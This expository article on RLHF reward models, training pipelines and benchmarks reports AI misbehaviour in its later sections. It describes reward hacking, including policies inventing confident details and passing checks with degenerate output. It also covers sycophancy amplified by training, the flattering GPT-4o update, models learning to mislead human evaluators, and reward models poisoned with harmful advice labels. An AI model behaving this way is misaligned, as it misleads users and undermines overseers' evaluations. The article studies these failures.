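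The results in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) are more mixed. Li compared methods across about 240 training runs in one framework. With 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, imitation 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and imitation 76.4%, but Li didn't test online methods such as GRPO at that size, so the most important comparison, between those methods and DPO, is missing. None of the DPO variants Li tested was significantly better than the original. On a harder mathematics test, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 19 points to about half a point.

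*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* found that GRPO on stored responses lowered its model's score to 87.3%, while GRPO on fresh ones left it at 93.7%. Offline DPO did not lower the score, which was 94.2% after training. But the DPO run used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the data, so it may simply have changed the model less.

I would still expect fresh responses to win when they are affordable, and for many agents they aren't.

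A research agent may spend many minutes searching the web before it receives one reward. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore had its agent attempt each task several times in advance, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 such pairs with DPO. This saves time during training, but *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* reports that training a coding model entirely on stored programs and their test results can make the model collapse.

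### One batch of Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) documents the whole loop for an NVIDIA model with about 32 billion parameters. Human judgement enters through the judge, a much larger model that NVIDIA trained partly on HelpSteer3 and on public votes between chatbots. Each batch then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in all.
2. The program arranges each prompt's responses in a circle, and the judge compares each one only with its neighbours. That takes 16 comparisons per prompt, where comparing every pair would take 120. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of order.
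3. The judge reasons about the two responses, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).
4. If the two scores are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. The first response gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount.
5. Each response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.
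6. The program adjusts the reward for length, and GRPO updates the policy.

Suppose the judge scores two emails 4 each and gives the pair a ranking of 2. After the tie-break, the first email has 5.5 and the second has 2.5. The tie-break can thus separate two emails by more than scores of 5 and 4 would. If the first email gets 4 in its other comparison, its base reward is 4.75.

NVIDIA added the length adjustment because responses grew quickly during training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Longer reasoning led to slightly better scores, even on requests that needed little thought, so the policy learned to write more of it. The judge never sees the reasoning, so the better scores did not come from a bias toward longer text.

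The adjustment compares lengths only within a group, so answers aren't penalized because their prompt needs a long answer. The shortest answer gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between. The program subtracts the group's average weight from each answer's weight and multiplies the result by 0.5, then does the same for the reasoning. If our email has the shortest answer and the average weight is 0.4, it gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30. The shortest answer also gets a bonus of 0.5 if its base reward is in the group's top fifth, so a short, useless email doesn't get the bonus. With the bonus, our email would reach 5.55, assuming its reasoning is of average length. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

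Training can make responses too long or too short. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, chat responses grew because the reward model gave long ones higher scores, while in some mathematics runs responses shrank until performance fell.

### What later Nemotron models changed

Yang and colleagues began with the same pretrained model as *Nemotron 3 Nano* and used the same kind of judge and the same length adjustment, but compared all 120 pairs of responses. One odd verdict then affects a fifteenth of a response's score instead of half, but the judge has to make 7.5 times as many comparisons. They ran this stage of training for only about 30 steps. Their model did much better on Arena-Hard, but so much else had changed that the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the extra comparisons.

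*Nemotron 3 Ultra* moved to a larger judge because NVIDIA found that bigger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller judges. The new judge can also follow written principles, so developers can change what it rewards without retraining it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaced comparisons within the group with comparisons against one fixed response from Gemma 4, an open Google model. This again takes 16 comparisons per prompt, one for each response. The reward is the average of the judge's scores on several rubrics.

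### Rufus-Air: a borrowed reward model

Chang and colleagues used a publicly available reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and commissioned no new human labels. People's judgements still shaped the result through the labels that Skywork's team had collected.

HelpSteer3's prompts were varied, but the reward model could not reliably score the responses to them, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Chang and colleagues instead settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, without its responses or labels. The policy generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and a penalty lowered the positive scores of responses that were too long. The team chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to responses from the current policy.

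The win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The other benchmarks the team tracked moved by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing score was still below the 60.3% of the official chat model built on the same pretrained model. A language model judged these tests, so they don't show directly whether people preferred the new responses.

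### Several rewards, one model

A developer usually wants the same model to be good at mathematics, code and conversation. The direct approach is to mix the prompts and score each response with the scorer that suits it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a main training stage that uses automatic checks for some prompts and a reward model for others. The scorers may use different scales, so a correct answer might score 1 and a good email 17. GRPO puts both on one scale by dividing by the standard deviation, and DPO uses only the order of the scores.

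Lanchantin and colleagues compared mixing with training in sequence, using online DPO throughout:

| Training | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

When chat training came last, the model lost more in mathematics than it had gained. Yet Rufus-Air put preference training last, after seven other stages, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also put it after the automatically checked tasks. Chang and colleagues argue that the easier a reward is to exploit, the less time a policy should spend training on it. Their final stage lasted only 29 iterations, which may explain why the earlier skills survived.

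Yang and colleagues ordered their training stages to limit interference between them. Training on strict instructions made the model worse at open-ended chat, while preference training barely affected its instruction following, so they taught instructions first and then repaired the chat with preference training. They say the best order depends on the model, and they used a different one for this model's predecessor.

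A third option is to train a separate specialist for each skill and merge them into one student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the specialist in the relevant skill assigns its own probability to each token. If the student gave a token 20% and the specialist gives it 40%, the token's advantage is ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. If the specialist gives it 10%, the advantage is −0.69. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* combined more than ten specialists this way, and preference training produced only one of them, the chat specialist.

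Yang and colleagues found distillation much faster than preference training. It raised their model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training took 160 steps to reach 80.7. But the 52 steps don't include the preference training that one of the teachers had already been through.

### Back to the labellers

"Online" in these experiments means that the responses are new. The reward model usually stays the same, so the human labels behind it go stale as the policy changes. A full round of human feedback would go like this:

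1. Sample responses from the current policy, including on prompts where it does badly.
2. Choose which pairs people should see, at random or by active selection, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls active learning.
3. Have labellers compare the responses, and keep some of the new pairs for testing.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs together, so that it learns to penalise new mistakes and still penalises old ones.
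5. Train the policy against the new reward model, then repeat.

With DPO, the new pairs can go straight into the policy's training, and step 4 disappears.

Recent reports describe repeated rounds of training but rarely explain how the responses were labelled. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA ran several rounds of preference training, tested the policy after each one and assembled data aimed at its weaknesses. The report doesn't say whether people labelled the new responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* mentions newly collected preference data without giving the amount or the source.

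In each round, developers also have to choose which model to measure distance from. If they keep the original model as the reference, the KL penalty limits the total change, but it may also hold back improvements that people have approved. If they switch to the latest policy, the penalty starts again from zero and the model can drift a little further every round. To find out whether the drift is an improvement, developers can ask people to compare the new policy's responses with the old one's. Average rewards can't show this, because a retrained reward model may add a different constant to its scores.

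## Testing a reward model before and after it is used

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs that they kept out of its training data. They measure its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs where it gives the higher score to the response the labeller chose. Random scores would average 50%.

### The ceiling on accuracy

If seven in ten people prefer one email to another and the test records one person's choice, even a perfect reward model will match that choice only 70% of the time. The labellers in OpenAI's projects typically agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. That figure alone doesn't fix the ceiling:

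- If every pair divides people equally sharply, the split must be about 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. The ceiling is then 84%.
- If people agree completely on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling is 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 73%.

InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% of its labellers' choices, and the labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. How good the model was depends on why they disagreed. If each labeller had about a one in six chance of picking the worse response on every comparison, a perfect model would match about 84% of their choices, and this one was about 11 points short. If they all agreed on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, a perfect model would match only about 73%, and this one was almost perfect. Using the majority choice of three labellers as the test label would raise a perfect model's score to 93% in the first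 case. In the second it would stay at 73%, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

### Calibration

A Bradley-Terry reward model also predicts how often people will choose one response over another. It is calibrated if people choose the responses about as often as it predicts. To check this, a developer collects the test pairs in which the model gives one response about a 70% chance of being chosen, then counts how often labellers chose that response. If they chose it in 700 of 1,000 pairs, the model is calibrated at that level. If they chose it in only 600, the model is overconfident. The developer then repeats the count at other levels, such as 60%, 80% and 90%.

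Accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model is overconfident. If a developer multiplies every score by 3, the order of the responses stays the same, and so does the accuracy. But a gap of 0.85 between two responses, which predicts a 70% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, becomes 2.55, which predicts 93%. In reinforcement learning, tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting the KL penalty to a third, so the policy moves further than the labels justify. GRPO avoids this when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing all scores by a number chosen to make the predictions match a separate set of labels.

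A reward model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them, so developers need to test accuracy as well as calibration. They also need to check calibration separately for different groups of pairs, since overconfidence about long emails can cancel out underconfidence about short ones in the overall result.

### RewardBench 2

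One way to avoid the ceiling is to test with responses that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of 1,865 prompts built this way. About 70% of the prompts came from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models were unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers also removed any overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Otherwise, a link between scores on RewardBench 2 and those tests might only reflect shared questions.

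| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | A vote among models' answers, then people |
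| Safety | 450 | They comply when they shouldn't | Rubrics and people |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several others are right | People |

Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a test with two options, which leaves more room to tell weak models apart. For the precise instructions, all four responses come from the same model, so that the one that follows the instruction isn't also much better or worse written than the others.

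The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among right answers. If "red" scored far above "green", reinforcement learning would teach the policy to say "red" every time.

Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% in the focus category but only 66.3% in the precise instructions category.

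### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues then checked whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters write 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, then used each of 113 reward models to score the responses and select the highest-scoring one. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87.

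The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
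|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tülu, similar training prompts | 8 | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, with a lower score | 1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tülu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

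Among the first eight reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The differences between the policies after PPO are small enough to be due to chance, especially since the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings. They could use the benchmark to identify bad reward models but not to rank the acceptable ones.

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy. Tülu and Llama Instruct both start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, so they differ in their later training. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, which may partly explain the result. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training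 recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Best-of-n sampling closely resembles the benchmark because the model that writes the responses stays the same, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy moves towards text that the benchmark doesn't cover. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores four emails 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 gives it almost no signal, even if the order is right. But training averages over thousands of responses, so random scoring errors partly cancel out. That may be why a reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 did as well as one with 68.5.

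### The most accurate judge and the best teacher

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported a similar gap for generative reward models. Their policies wrote short stories, and a large "gold" judge took the place of human readers:

1. The researchers trained the gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. They counted the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, the gold judge picked the higher-voted story 79% of the time.
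2. The gold judge labelled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge gave only a verdict and learned by supervised fine-tuning. The other reasoned first and learned by reinforcement learning.
3. The smaller judges trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the program dropped the pair if the verdicts cancelled out.
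4. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training. The researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

On the fixed test of 1,000 pairs, the judges that reasoned first matched the gold judge's labels more often at every size. But the verdict-only judges usually trained better policies. The table shows their lead in the highest rating each policy reached:

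| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the verdict-only judge | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
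| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. Training with the version that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than using the final version.

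Overall accuracy doesn't show where a judge makes its mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 test pairs. One makes its mistakes on stories in verse, which the policy never writes, and the other on stories with twist endings, which the policy writes constantly. Each mistake the second judge makes trains the policy in the wrong direction. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't measure it.

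Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 for a verdict-only judge of the same size, 1,549 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1,719 for one with 14 billion. With reasoning judges, the gains were less steady, and the 8-billion-parameter judge gave slightly better results than the largest. Across all the runs with verdict-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. These "scaling laws" were made by fitting six numbers to 16 results, so they summarise this experiment and may not predict others.

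The main weakness is that the gold judge is a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the other models, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from a policy trained by a verdict-only judge 42 times, which is too close to half to be conclusive. No people judged the stories. A policy could also be rated highly even if its stories were repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of a policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

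### What one accuracy figure hides

A reward model can be good at spotting harmful text and poor at spotting errors. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench, which measures six qualities separately: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers froze each reward model and trained a small classifier to predict a quality from the model's hidden state. No model ranked near the top on all six. For example, RM-Mistral-7B scored 74.5% on correctness and 67.3% on harmlessness, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 72.6% on correctness and 90.9% on harmlessness.

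A successful classifier shows that the hidden state contains the information, although the final score may not use it. Still, when Huo and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models, the classifier results for each quality had a correlation above 0.8 with the policies' win rates. The reward models differed mainly in how much data they had trained on, so predicting win rates may be easier for them than for unrelated models.

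During training, the researchers also used the hidden states to flag and leave out of the PPO update any response whose hidden state was far from all the typical examples of the six qualities. The policy's win rate was 62.5% with this filter, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of responses at random.

Many reward models also favour the same style whatever the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles. Each response is paired with a prompt that it fits better than the other three do. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always favours the same style would be right for only one prompt in four. The best of 24 models ranked the right response first 49.3%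 of the time.

That model, Qwen3-235B, was also sensitive to wording. Given three paraphrases of the same request, it ranked the four responses in the same order all three times in only 16% of cases. A scalar Skywork model was almost as accurate, at 49.2%, and gave the same order in 58% of cases. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses. Zhou and Li didn't test whether a better score leads to a better policy.

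Predicting what one particular person wants is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 pairs of responses, in which one response meets a user's personal criteria and the other avoids them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the user's criteria in the prompt, it was right at least 97.8% of the time, so the difficulty was in working out the criteria. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made most reward models less accurate, but using a second model to turn those questions into criteria generally reversed the drop.

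The evidence that Ma and colleagues' test predicts later performance is weak, although they present it as a good predictor. Across six reward models, the test's rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier personalised tests. Yet the least accurate reward model, which was right 49% to 59% of the time, produced the second-best policy.

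Long documents change which kind of reward model does best. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choosing among two to four research reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, averaged 78.9% across the tasks, compared with 63.8% for the best scalar model. The reports in each comparison were within 10% of each other in length, so a preference for long text couldn't help much.

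The judges' accuracy depended on the procedure. Reordering the reports changed it by up to 7 points. Asking for a separate score for each report, instead of a comparison, lowered it by 25 to 28 points, largely because judges gave so many reports an 80 or an 85. Judging by criteria that weren't in the rubric was the most common cause (63.5%) of the 52 mistakes the researchers examined. The correct answers came from AI judges with detailed rubrics, and people removed only the cases they completely disagreed with. This may have given the generative judges an advantage.

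### A sequence of tests

A developer can start with the cheap tests and save the expensive ones for the reward models that pass:

1. Have several people label the same sample of pairs. Low agreement means that some of the reward model's apparent errors are disagreements among people.
2. Measure accuracy on new prompts, separately for each subject. This detects memorised training data and neglected subjects. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 2 points, so small differences between models mean little.
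3. Check calibration at several levels of confidence, and separately for short and long responses. This detects overconfidence that would push the policy too far.
4. Paraphrase the prompt, pad the worse response or, for a judge, swap the order. If the preference changes, the reward model is responding to something other than quality.
5. Run the specialised tests that match the intended use. They detect weaknesses that an average hides, such as poor judgement of long reports.
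6. Have the policy write 16 responses to each prompt, and ask people to compare the reward model's pick with one chosen at random. If they don't prefer the pick, the reward model can't rank this policy's responses, whatever its benchmark score.
7. Train the policy briefly with each of the remaining reward models and have people compare the results. This detects a reward model that ranks responses well but trains a policy badly.
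8. During the full training run, have people label fresh pairs from the current policy, then measure accuracy and calibration again. If either gets worse, the reward model's original labels have gone stale, and the developer needs to retrain it or stop.

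## How training exploits errors in the reward

A reward model that is right about nearly every response can still produce a bad policy. Training favours responses that score highly, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. With more optimisation, the policy produces more of the overrated responses. Over-optimisation means training so much against an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

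### A rare flaw that wins

Suppose a model's emails to the landlord vary in quality, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 correctly. The remaining one cites an invented law. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model gives it 5, more than almost any honest email can earn. The developer samples n emails and keeps the one with the highest score:

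| Emails sampled | Chance that one cites the invented law | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

With up to 100 samples, selection mostly picks good emails. With 1,000, it usually picks one that mentions the invented law, and the selected email is slightly worse on average than an email picked at random.

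Ordinary noise in the score does less damage. If the score is the sum of quality and an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the score is error and the other half is a real gain in quality. If quality falls while the score rises, this suggests that the reward model makes some large errors, often on text unlike its training data.

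### The first measurement

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

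The gold score rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grew. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n sampling: gain in quality = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, for a gain of 1.25. This corresponds to a divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. At 25 nats, the gain returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

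Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce a similar effect, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

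### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model adds risk without adding benefit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which allows twice the divergence but raises the best gain by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some settings. The experiments involved selecting or reweighting existing responses, so the rule still needs testing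 on policies that are being trained.

Quality doesn't always fall when training exploits errors in the reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters and measured the share of the reward gain that had no matching gain in gold score. If the reward rises by 2 points and the gold score by 1.1, that share is 45%. By the end of training, the share was between 41% and 66%, but quality had levelled off rather than dropped. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. With a penalty one-fifth as large, quality fell slightly after its peak.

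A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) got worse much faster. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 unseen examples fell from 50% to 33%. Its KL divergence was still only about 0.007 nats. By the end, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

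### When the reward model misreads people

People may choose a long answer because it is thorough, and a reward model may learn to reward the length. Wang and colleagues wrote programs that each removed one habit from a response, such as formatting or a closing disclaimer, and left the other words alone. If this lowered the reward by more than the gold score, the reward model had overvalued the habit. Formatting accounted for 35% of the reward gain not matched by the gold score when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, but for at most 4% when the reward model was built from Llama. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the unmatched gain, partly overlapping with formatting. In one setting, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens, although the gold standard slightly favoured shorter responses in the training pairs.

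Released models show the same pattern. In the Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 series, formatting became more common during preference training and then stayed level during training with rewards from automatic checks. Other reward models have stranger errors. One in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to apologies.

A policy learns the particular mistakes of its own reward model. Wang and colleagues asked each policy ordinary factual questions, then asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist:

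| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident details, so policies invented them. The Llama reward model came to give higher scores to responses that explained how to look something up, and policies began doing that instead of answering the question.

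Automatic checks can also pass poor responses. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that required exactly five numbers in the response. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. When the researchers trained five models on checks like this, the average pass rate rose from 27% to 45%, while a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

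### When people reward the wrong answer

Sometimes the reward model correctly predicts which answer people will prefer, but they prefer the worse one. The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training magnifies labellers' bias towards agreement. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that the law lets them stop paying rent until the boiler works, and labellers choose agreement over correction 55% of the time. The reward for agreeing is then 0.2 higher than the reward for correcting. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of 0.1 agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model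 is confident of the facts and agrees only 1% of the time, the figure rises to only about 7%.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions that contained a user's mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Wang and colleagues, however, found no increase in sycophancy, and their reward models scored agreeable wrong answers about the same as other answers. A model had labelled their data, so the labels may not have fully reflected people's preference for agreement.

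Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that models would be less sycophantic if someone other than the prompt's author judged the responses, because that person is less likely to share the author's misconception.

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People judged responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes to judge each answer to a question and 10 minutes to judge each program.

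| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The responses were hardly more correct after training. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. The question-answering model had learned to invent more believable evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, wrong answers fooled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. These are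 small models from 2024, and people with more time or with AI tools might catch more of the errors.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, including some to memory and training data, combined to weaken its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

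A modest change in the rewards' weights can change which response scores higher. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward is added to the main reward with a weight of 0.5, the frank response scores 0.05 higher overall. If the weight is 0.7, the flattering response scores 0.05 higher.

The update did well in OpenAI's general tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor check because OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the new reward had trained the model to optimize.

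The release finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user metrics look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

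### How 1,000 bad labels spread

Reassuring but harmful advice could also get past labellers who lack specialist knowledge. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested how far the effects of such labels spread. They took two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, the same family that Rufus-Air's developers took their reward model from, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of responses about either medicine or finance, always labelling the harmful response as better. In one pair, a two-year-old has just had her first seizure during a fever. The response labelled better plays down the need for urgent care, and the other recommends that a doctor see her that day.

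As a control, the researchers trained the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was preferred. The table shows how often the Llama-based version then scored a harmful response above a sound one. A different language model wrote the test pairs.

| Training | Advice on eight subjects | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% |
| Politer medical answers | 9.5% | 0.1% |
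| Harmful medical answers | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Harmful financial answers | 97.6% | 36.9% |

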